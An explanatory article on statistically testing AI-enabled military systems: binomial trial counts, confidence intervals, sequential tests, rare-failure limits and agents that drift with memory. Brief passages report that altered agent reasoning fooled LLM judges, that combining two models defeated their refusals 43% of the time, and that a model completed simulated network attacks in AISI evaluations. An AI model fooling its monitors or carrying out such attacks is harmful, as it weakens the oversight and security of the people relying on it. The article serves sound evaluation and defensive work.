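Some ordinary testing habits stop working, even when the odds of each response are stable. Suppose a targeting aid analyses a drone's video and lists the vehicles that a crew may attack. Testers show it a scene with two armoured vehicles and an ambulance, and the aid passes if it leaves the ambulance off the list. It passes the first trial and the first two repeats of the same scene, but on the third repeat it lists the ambulance.

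A programmer used to conventional code would have stopped after the first trial. If the aid lists the ambulance in a quarter of runs, a team that ran the check once would have a 75% chance of approving it. If the team required three passes in a row, it would still approve the aid 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). One pass proves only that the aid can get this scene right. The four trials also don't establish that the failure rate is a quarter, because an aid that fails one run in ten would fail at least once in four trials about a third of the time.

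Reproducing a failure to find its cause also becomes unreliable. An engineer runs the scene again, and the ambulance stays off the list. She changes a setting she suspects, runs the scene three more times and gets three passes. If the true failure rate is a quarter, she had a 42% chance of getting those passes even if her change did nothing. She needs a record of the failed run and everything that went into it. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record every outside interaction during a run, such as calls to the model and data it retrieved, and later replay the run with the recordings in place of the live sources. A successful replay reproduces only what the tool recorded, which may not include everything that matters in the deployed system.

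Exact-match regression tests raise false alarms when responses vary. Such a test stores an approved answer and reports a fault whenever a later version gives a different one, even if the aid has only listed the same two armoured vehicles in the opposite order. After enough false alarms, people stop reading them. Richard and colleagues want regression testing to move from "binary sameness" to statistical comparisons that allow for ordinary variation.

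The last habit is assuming that failures follow a known distribution. Reliability engineers often assume that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, and gunnery tables rely on misses following a familiar curve. These assumptions let testers draw conclusions from a few dozen trials about events too rare to appear in them. Testers may have no good reason to assume any particular distribution for the failures of a learned component.

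Suppose two targeting aids each fail in 5% of test scenes. One fails at random, while the other fails whenever a vehicle is under a camouflage net, which was the case in 5% of the scenes. If an enemy covers all its vehicles with nets, the first will still fail 5% of the time, but the second will fail every time.

Failures in different trials can also share a cause. If testers film all their scenes on one bright morning, ten failures may be one problem with low sun, counted ten times. Richard and colleagues note that correlated errors can leave an estimated average usable while making the stated uncertainty too small. A test report would then give roughly the right success rate with too narrow a margin of error.

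### When the odds themselves move

The argument against testing becomes much stronger for software agents built around an AI model, which can use outside tools and keep a memory. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current methods could justify in agents used for command and control, the work of directing forces in an operation. They excluded classical machine learning, such as a frozen classifier in a drone, and generative AI that answers a single request without retained context.

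The researchers extracted 240 practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They included a practice only if there was enough detail to show what it examined, at which stage of a system's life and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, such as security, robustness and human-machine teaming, and three stages: component tests, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring in service. The researchers also interviewed a dozen people from test organisations, defence acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

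For each method, they asked what it assumes about the test article. They kept an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. This left eight assumptions in four clusters, and they argue that agents weaken all eight.

| Cluster | What established methods assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe relevant behaviour in advance and sort it into classes | Agents work out new actions from their goals |
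| | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| | The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | Agents can gain tools and helpers after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, and memory persists |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
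| | The objective stays the same throughout | Agents reorder their priorities |
| Composability | Component tests are a guide to the assembled system | Agents feed each other free-form text |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents work fast and are hard to follow |

The assumption about repeated trials matters most here because it doesn't require identical outputs. Shells from one gun satisfy it well enough, but an agent may not. Small differences build up over a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of going the usual way, all 20 will do so in only 67% of runs. Memory from one trial can also affect the next, which makes the trials dependent and lets the odds drift.

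Testers can wipe the agent's memory before each trial to keep the odds of each response the same across trials. But those trials don't show how the agent will behave with the months of memory it will have in the field.

Richard and colleagues examine the consequences in five invented scenarios. In one, an agent in a naval task group maintains a shared picture of nearby ships and hands it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes sensor observations with the agent's earlier inferences, and the new watch officer can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a retest.

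Another agent drafts campaign plans, delegating the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to separate helpers. Two staffs who give it the same problem can get different plans, even though neither staff has made a mistake. The parts of a single plan can also conflict, for instance by putting the same unit in two places at once.

A third agent coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters. If it reorders their priorities, testers can't tell from the output whether it responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. When a new partner joins a coalition, its system brings its own rules of engagement, and the certified list of connections is immediately out of date.

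In the last scenario, an agent that reassigns units proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the main attack's screening unit one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would count both as reassignments and might sample only the harmless maintenance move.

### Ten claims and what could support them

For each cluster except supervisability, the researchers asked what testers would have to establish for test results to support conclusions about how a system will behave in the field. They arrived at ten claims.

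Three of the claims concern specifying the system. Testers would have to show that the agent has a bounded mission, that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. Makers of self-driving cars already state the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and the researchers suggest adapting this practice to military missions. They concede that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance, since the enemy is trying to change it. Evaluators could use a second language model to judge plans, but that model would need testing too. In one experiment the review cites, altering an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

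Testing stability involves another three tasks. Testers need to distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal run-to-run variation, which they can measure by running the same task many times with the model version, tools and starting memory fixed. They also need to trace the change to its source and judge whether it was warranted. To trace it, they can alter one memory item at a time and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. Finally, they need to show that an authorised correction reaches, in time, everything that depends on the old information. This is harder because the agent may act on bad information before every copy of it has been replaced.

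The remaining four apply to groups of agents. After testing the individual agents, testers must re-establish confidence in the group as a whole, observe and characterise the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin and measure how errors spread, and detect behaviour that emerges only in the group. The review cites an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. It also cites a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs, so a tester who ran each design once could easily pick the wrong one.

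Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that a military AI system with varying responses will behave acceptably in the field. They think it could support four narrower claims if the methods mature: that the agent works within a bounded mission, that evaluators can judge the path it took as well as its answer, that software enforces rules while the agent runs, and that testers have measured its run-to-run variation. Some evidence can only come from use in service, so the decision to field an agent would stay open, with an expiry date on the evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

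### What a review of documents can show

A review like this can show what published methods assume, which is useful because a program office could follow every instruction and still learn little about the agent it fields. The review can't show that test teams work this way. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programs may have closed some of the gaps, and that public documents under-represent the informal skill of people who run test ranges. Their interviews help only a little, because they found the interviewees through personal relationships.

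The review also does not show that established methods produce wrong results when applied to agents. The researchers compared the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods and reasoned about where the two conflict, without running any agents. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

The result that agents weaken all eight assumptions is also less striking than it sounds, because the paper lists only assumptions that agents weaken. It doesn't report how many of the 240 practices depend on each one, so readers would have to request the dataset from the researchers to check whether agents undermine most of testing or a small but important part.

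Testers could settle some of this by measuring an agent's success rate on a fixed set of planning tasks with an empty memory, letting a headquarters use it for three months, and then measuring it again on the same tasks with its memory intact. If the two rates were close, the original results would still be valid for those tasks despite the agent's new memories. A large difference would mean the results had become outdated even though nobody had changed the code.

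## Estimating a success probability from repeated trials

If a planning agent completes 16 of 20 tasks with an empty memory and 13 of the same 20 three months later, it may have got worse, or the difference may be due to chance. A pass/fail verdict can't show which, because it depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 15, the agent passes and then fails, but with 12 it passes both times. Testers need an estimate of the success probability, which is the long-run share of trials that meet the requirement, and a measure of how far off that estimate could be.

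Testers can learn little from a single failure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that a user may accept a classifier that gets one case in 10,000 wrong, so testers can judge it only by statistically evaluating many test cases. For military systems built on language models, O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, describes repeating one prompt many times and scoring each answer as successful or unsuccessful. The wording of the answers may differ every time, but O'Brien sees a problem only if the system switches between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

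### The binomial model and its two conditions

Once testers have scored each trial, and if they have scored it correctly, they can treat the series like tosses of a biased coin. This is the binomial model. If every trial succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is

*n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The fraction at the front is the number of orders in which *k* successes can occur, and the rest is the probability of each order.

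The invented anti-tank missile must hit 90% of the time. If its true hit probability is exactly 90%, it has a 35% chance of ten hits in ten shots, a 39% chance of nine, and a 26% chance of eight or fewer. A rule requiring at least nine hits in ten shots would therefore reject this adequate missile about a quarter of the time.

The model requires that the trials be independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds in another, and that *p* stay the same throughout.

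An assistant that keeps notes between prompts can break the first condition. Suppose testers ask it the same question 59 times, and it saves its first answer and repeats it. They will record either 59 successes or 59 failures, which is only as much evidence as one trial would give. If its first answer is right 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of a perfect score. If the testers wiped its memory before each prompt, that chance would be less than one in a billion.

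The second condition fails when the chance of success drifts during the test. A jammer that overheats might succeed in 48 of its first 50 trials and 38 of the next 50. The overall rate of 86% would be too low for the cool jammer and too high for the hot one. Testers can detect some drift by plotting the results in order or comparing the first half of the test with the second. O'Brien advises them to keep the system fixed during each test and repeat the test after updates. The odds also differ between trials run in different weather or against different targets, but a single *p* still makes sense if testers draw those conditions at random from the mix they expect in use.

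### How many straight successes are enough

Suppose a buyer requires a success probability of at least *R*. The simplest test plan is to run *n* trials and accept the system only if every one succeeds. The buyer also chooses a confidence level, *C*, meaning that a system whose success probability is below *R* should pass the test at most 1 − *C* of the time.

A system that falls just short of *R* passes all *n* trials with a probability of about *R*ⁿ, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The plan therefore works if *R*ⁿ is no larger than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because ln(*R*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

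*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Testers need 59 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time. They divide ln(0.05) by ln(0.95), or −2.996 by −0.0513, which gives 58.4, and round up. The same calculation gives the other numbers of straight successes below.

| Required success probability | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
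| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate, so cutting the tolerated rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many trials. Lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% has a much smaller effect, roughly halving the number of trials.

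The 95% confidence level describes the test plan, which passes an inadequate system at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being adequate. If a developer submits only systems that work 94% of the time, every system that passes a 59-trial test is inadequate.

The zero-failure plan also often rejects good systems. A system that succeeds 99% of the time, well above a 95% requirement, has only a 55% chance of 59 successes in a row. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing one or two failures and running more trials. With one failure allowed, the chance of passing is *R*ⁿ + *n* × (1 − *R*) × *R*ⁿ⁻¹. For *R* = 0.95, this first falls below 5% at *n* = 93. All three plans below support 95% success at 95% confidence.

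| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A program testing expensive missiles may still prefer to fire only 59 shots and accept a substantial risk of rejecting a good design, but one that can rerun its software overnight has little reason to accept that risk.

### Intervals for small samples

Often nobody has set a pass mark, and testers just want to estimate the success probability from their results. They can report an interval, the range of success probabilities reasonably compatible with the data.

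The usual textbook 95% confidence interval for a success probability is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed share of successes and *n* is the number of trials. It rests on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few trials, the approximation can fail badly. If a system succeeds in all ten of its trials, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten trials cannot prove that the system will always succeed.

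The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works directly from the binomial model. If a system succeeds in 3 of 10 trials, the top of the interval is the value of *p* at which three or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 65%. The bottom is the value at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 7%. Wilson's method, from 1927, adjusts the bell-curve formula to work better near 0 and 100%. A Bayesian method, explained below, gives similar answers.

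| Method, 95% interval | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 2 to 58% | 30 to 90% | 100 to 100% |
| Exact | 7 to 65% | 26 to 88% | 69 to 100% |
| Wilson | 11 to 60% | 31 to 83% | 72 to 100% |
| Bayesian, all values equally likely at first | 11 to 61% | 31 to 83% | 72 to 99.8% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the right answer. They simulated 80,000 test results from known success probabilities, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 trials each. Even with 100 trials, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results thousands of times, also did poorly. The exact method gave intervals wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

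Their main simulation gives the Bayesian method some advantage because it drew the true success probabilities evenly from 0 to 100%, as the Bayesian calculation assumes. The researchers also tried cases where models were likely to do very well or very badly, and in those cases the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones. However, these results average coverage over many possible systems. A weapon buyer who needs the stated error rate to hold for any true success probability has a reason to accept the exact method's wider intervals.

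None of these simple intervals accounts for related trials. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that came in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, where a system that finds the passage hard tends to miss all of them. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave the stated coverage at every sample size. A standard correction to the textbook formula still failed with small samples. Several drone passes over one parked truck would be related in the same way.

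### Three attempts in ten and six in ten

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they can break into computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic, a US AI company, announced in April 2026. One test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's finding that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it.

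A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The exact confidence intervals for the success rate are about 7 to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26 to 88% for the second. A true rate of 45% is well within both intervals, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance.

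Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equal, so it is better to compare the results directly. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts, six of them by the newer one. If the checkpoints were equally good and only chance decided which attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of the nine 18% of the time. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur 37% of the time. These percentages come from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference established.

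A Bayesian calculation that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand for each checkpoint gives about a 90% probability that the newer one is better. This sounds more favourable than the first answer but is consistent with it, because the counts make an improvement likely without establishing it. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard.

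AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no other model, including the earlier Mythos version, had completed it. This result makes a real improvement more plausible than the first pair of counts does alone.

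When two versions attempt the same set of varied tasks, testers can learn more by comparing them task by task, because a hard task then affects both versions. The planning agent's successes fell by three over three months. This could mean that three tasks went from success to failure and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would be for the worse one time in eight. But if seven tasks got worse and four got better, the same totals would be much weaker evidence of decline. Bowyer and colleagues recommend analyzing each task's two results as a pair because the resulting intervals are usually narrower.

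### Borrowing evidence from simulation and earlier tests

By the time a system reaches field trials, its developers have usually tested it many times on benches and in simulators. The binomial calculations above don't use those results, but testers can include them with Bayesian estimation.

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each success probability seems before the new trials. Weighting each probability by how well it predicts the new results gives an updated distribution, called the posterior. If the prior makes every value equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, and its average is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). Earlier trials count as extra successes and failures.

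Suppose a missile hits in 95 of 100 simulated firings and then in 18 of 20 real ones, and the buyer wants to know the probability that it meets its 90% hit-rate requirement in the field. That probability depends on how much weight each simulated firing gets relative to a real one.

| Weight on each simulated firing | Average estimate | Probability of meeting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 86% | 35% |
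| One-fifth of a real firing | 90% | 60% |
| Same as a real firing | 93% | 93% |

In *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) argue for borrowing because using all the available data gives more precise estimates and makes operational testing more efficient. Their main example is the Stryker, a family of US Army armoured vehicles with published results from both developmental and operational tests. They compare three ways of combining these results.

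A hierarchical model fits all the data together. It can include known relationships, such as vehicles being less reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing, but analysts have to refit the whole model when new data arrive. With fixed down-weighting, analysts use one phase's results as the prior for the next and give those results less weight if the system or its surroundings have changed. The normalised power prior estimates the weight from the data, which relies less on the analysts' judgement but takes much more computing.

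Borrowing is controversial because the prior can largely determine the result. In the missile example, changing the weight on the simulation moves the answer from 35% to 93% without any new firings. Twenty real shots are also too few to determine the right weight, since 18 hits are consistent with both an accurate simulator and a far too optimistic one. Running the simulator another 10,000 times won't correct for a factor it leaves out, such as dust.

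Bowyer and colleagues add that an informative prior gives the best intervals only if it matches the truth, which testers rarely know, and that an arbitrary prior introduces bias. They use priors that give all success rates equal weight, so that only the test results determine the intervals. This is a sensible default for comparing language models, where another hundred trials may cost little. It is less suitable for a missile program that can afford 20 shots and has spent years learning about the missile in other ways.

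Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the weight given to borrowed data, and when. A program office that chooses it after seeing the field results can pick whichever weight gets its system accepted. If testers fix the weight beforehand and also publish an estimate based on the field results alone, decision-makers can see how much of their confidence comes from those results.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

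Suppose a test team plans 59 trials with no failures allowed, to show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time. One trial fails. The team knows that 93 trials with one failure would support the same conclusion, so it runs another 34. They all succeed, and the team reports that conclusion.

That confidence is wrong, because the system had two chances to pass. A system that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing the first 59 trials and another 2.6% chance of failing once and then passing the extension. The plan's error rate is therefore 7.5%, not 5%. If the team would also extend to 124 trials after a second failure, the rate rises to 9.3%. Each table entry is correct for a team that chose it in advance, but moving to the next entry after each failure adds another chance of wrongly passing the system. Stopping early because the first results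 look good also raises the error rate, since most series of trials will at some point show a higher success rate than the system's true one.

Testers can look at results as they arrive if they build the looking into the plan. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on military problems in the United States during the Second World War, devised the best-known method, the sequential probability ratio test. Testers first choose a success probability they would reject and one they would accept, say 80% and 95%. After each trial they calculate how much better the acceptable value explains the results so far:

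ratio = (probability of the results if *p* = 95%) / (probability of the results if *p* = 80%)

The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each failure by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. With error rates of about 5% in each direction, Wald's rule is to accept the system when the ratio reaches 19, reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise run another trial. A system with no failures passes after 18 trials. A system with one early failure passes after 27 at the soonest, because it takes about eight successes to offset the failure. A system that fails its first three trials is rejected.

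A fixed-length test would need 50 trials, with five failures allowed, to keep both error rates at 5%. Wald's test would average roughly 20 to 30 trials if the true success probability were 80% or 95%. If the probability is between those values, the test usually takes longer and may run past 50 trials, so teams need a maximum number of trials and a rule for what to do if they reach it.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test for the related problem of deciding which of two robot control programs (policies) succeeds more often. Someone has to reset the room after every attempt, so robotics researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials of each policy. Wald's original test requires two specific success rates to compare, which researchers don't know in advance.

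Researchers using STEP, the method developed by Snyder and colleagues, first set a maximum number of trials and a total risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP divides that risk evenly among the planned trials. For each possible score at each stage, a computer calculates how likely that score would be if the new policy were no better. The test stops if the score is unlikely enough to fit within the risk allowed so far. For comparison, Snyder and colleagues repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials, as simulated results came in. Used this way, Barnard's test produced more false positives than its stated limit, while the sequential methods stayed within theirs.

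STEP's results show that the number of trials needed depends strongly on the size of the difference. The real-robot comparisons below allowed a 5% risk, and the simulated ones allowed 1%.

| Task | Success rates in all recorded trials | Trials of each before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, familiar and unfamiliar objects, real robot | 80% and 28% | 8 to 13 |
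| Putting a carrot on a plate, real robot | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 131 |
| Stacking a cube, simulated | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The ranges come from different settings of the maximum number of trials. Raising it from 50 to 500 delayed the decision on the towel by only four trials, so researchers can set a high maximum without adding many trials when the difference is large. Across several simulated tasks, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the existing sequential methods. One of those methods has no maximum and remains valid however many trials a team runs, but it usually needs more trials to detect a small difference.

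The carrot result is useful but inconclusive. A team that ran 100 trials of each policy and reported only the percentages would probably have declared the policy with 76% the winner. STEP returned no decision because the evidence was too weak.

All of this still assumes independent trials. In the towel experiment, the researchers repeated each of five starting positions ten times, which isn't quite the same as drawing 50 positions at random. A sequential plan controls the risk of stopping at a lucky moment, but it doesn't correct for trials that share a cause of success or failure.

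Freeman and colleagues applied early stopping to the Stryker data, using Bayesian estimates to calculate how many fewer miles each variant could have driven. Here too, repeated checking can raise the rate of wrong acceptances unless the team accounts for those checks when setting its threshold.

### Failures too rare to demonstrate

Early stopping reduces the number of trials needed to estimate ordinary success rates, but ruling out very rare failures can still take an impractical number. Suppose the targeting aid from the previous section will analyse 10,000 scenes during a campaign, and its commander will accept a 10% chance that it ever lists an ambulance as a target. The aid must then make that mistake no more than about once in 95,000 scenes. Showing this with 95% confidence takes around 284,000 independent trials without the mistake. A run of 299 trials without it would still be compatible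 with 100 such mistakes in the campaign.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied this problem for conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their best-known example is the requirement that a critical system in a civil airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They explain that this is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

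They then considered the best result a test can produce, a long run with no failures at all. For someone with no prior knowledge, they calculate that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of running for another ten hours without failure, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would take about 114 years.

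A strong prior can make up for limited testing, but almost all of the confidence then comes from the prior. In another of their examples, a buyer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will pay for only a thousand hours of testing. The buyer essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to fix the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about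 a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers have proposed several other sources of confidence, including a developer's record and mathematical proof. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all ten of its previous uses, someone who knows nothing else would estimate the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or about 92%. That is useful, but far from showing a failure rate of one in a billion. Mathematical proof can rule out some faults, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may omit something that matters in the real world.

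Another proposal is to have separate teams each build a version of the program, so that the majority can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were unrelated, both would fail together only once in 100 million uses. Experiments showed a much smaller gain, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Two separately trained classifiers could both misidentify a vehicle under a camouflage net for the same reason.

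Designers can also make a system less dependent on its software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which safety analysts could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the plant needed. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence still takes 29,956 straight successes, which is feasible for a program on a test bench but not for a missile. A military system might get similar protection from a simple mechanical interlock or an independent check before firing, provided that the safeguard doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the software.

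Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument, and the replies it had drawn, twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computers had made it possible to run far more simulated trials. They accepted that this changed the limits of statistical testing, but said that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. If that program misses a certain kind of failure, running more trials won't reveal it.

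Littlewood and Strigini thought that people deciding whether to accept a system's risk should know if an honest calculation gives little ground for confidence. Some engineers they respected disagreed, rejecting failure probabilities for software altogether as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others concluded from the 1993 paper that, since nobody could demonstrate the required rate, regulators were right to certify aircraft software by checking that developers had followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system, and choosing between practices requires some view of how often the resulting systems would fail.

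*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini say their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit, although other writers have credited it with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the particular system, the evidence people can collect about it and what engineers already know about similar systems. A reactor shutdown program of a few lines and an air traffic control network with thousands of interacting parts have different limits.

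## Dividing trials between repetition and coverage of conditions

A test team with 200 trials could run 200 conditions once each, or 20 conditions ten times each. Repeating a condition shows whether the system responds the same way again, while adding a new condition shows whether the system works there too. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), repeating the same conditions gives some data on variability but doesn't adequately characterise a system across everything it could meet. Weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action can combine into billions or trillions of situations, so a team can only test a sample of them.

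The advice to favour new conditions over repeated trials is mostly right, but a team that tests each condition only once can't distinguish a system that fails 10% of the time in every condition from one that always fails in 10% of conditions.

### Two systems that succeed 90% of the time

System A has a 90% chance of success in every condition. System B always succeeds in nine conditions out of ten and always fails in the tenth, which is fog. If testers choose conditions at random and run each one once, every trial has a 90% chance of success with either system. Both will fail about 20 times in 200 trials, so testers can't tell from the success rate which system they have. If they recorded the weather, they might notice that all of B's failures happened in fog, but a few failures can easily have something in common by chance.

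Repeat runs quickly distinguish A from B. When testers run a condition twice, A gives one success and one failure 18% of the time, and B never does. If they run 20 conditions twice each, A has only a 2% chance of giving the same result both times in every condition.

Testers can save trials by repeating only the failures. Suppose a system fails in 5 of 50 conditions, and the team runs those five again. If the system always fails in those conditions, it will fail all five reruns. If it instead has a 10% chance of failing in any condition, it will probably succeed in four or five of the reruns, and its chance of failing all five is one in 100,000. The team must still report the original 45 out of 50 as the success rate, because replacing failures with successful reruns would raise the randomly failing system's score to nearly 100%.

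If A fails, an operator who has time can try again, and two attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. Retrying B in fog is useless, but a commander who knows that B fails in fog can avoid using it there, unless the enemy creates similar conditions with smoke. Most real systems fall somewhere between A and B.

### What repeat runs add to an estimate of the average

Suppose testers choose *m* conditions at random from the mix they expect in use and run each one *k* times. The standard error of their estimated success rate is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Its square, the variance, is

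variance of the estimate = (between-condition variance) / *m* + (within-condition variance) / (*m* × *k*)

Between-condition variance measures how much the success probability *p* differs across conditions. Within-condition variance comes from run-to-run variation, and for pass/fail results it is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the conditions. For system A, the between-condition variance is zero and the within-condition variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For system B, the between-condition variance is 0.09 and the within-condition variance is zero.

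Extra repeats only reduce the within-condition part of the formula. With 200 trials, the standard errors are:

| Plan | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 conditions, one run each | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 conditions, ten runs each | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A team that runs 20 conditions ten times each learns no more about A's average than if it ran 200 conditions once each, and much less about B's. If a new condition costs no more than a repeat run, spreading the trials across more conditions is therefore never worse for estimating the average.

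New conditions often do cost more. A drone team may have to drive to another site and set up its targets again. The most precise estimate for a given budget comes from running each condition about

*k* = √( (cost of setting up a condition / cost of one run) × (within-condition variance / between-condition variance) )

times. If a new site costs as much as nine flights and the two variances are equal, the team should fly three times at each site. With a budget worth 120 flights, it could visit ten sites and make 30 flights. If it flew only once at each site it would reach 12 sites, and its estimate would have about 25% more variance. The catch is that the team needs a rough idea of both variances beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot test.

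A team can also mix the two kinds of trial. It can, for example, run 140 conditions once, then pick 20 of them at random and run each three more times, for a total of 200 trials. Estimating the average from the first runs alone gives a standard error of 0.025 for either system, only slightly worse than with 200 conditions. The team can then use the repeats to tell which kind of system it has, because A has less than one chance in 4,000 of giving four identical results in all 20 repeated conditions.

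### Counting repeats as independent evidence

Suppose a team runs system B ten times in each of 20 conditions, two of which happen to be foggy, and records 180 successes in 200 trials. If the team treats these as 200 independent trials, the exact method from the previous section gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85 to 94%. But the nine repeat runs in each condition added no information about B's average. The correct calculation uses 18 successes in 20 conditions, which gives an interval of about 68 to 99%.

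There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 conditions is foggy. The team would then see 200 successes in a row and might report with 95% confidence that B succeeds at least 98.5% of the time, although its true success rate is 90%.

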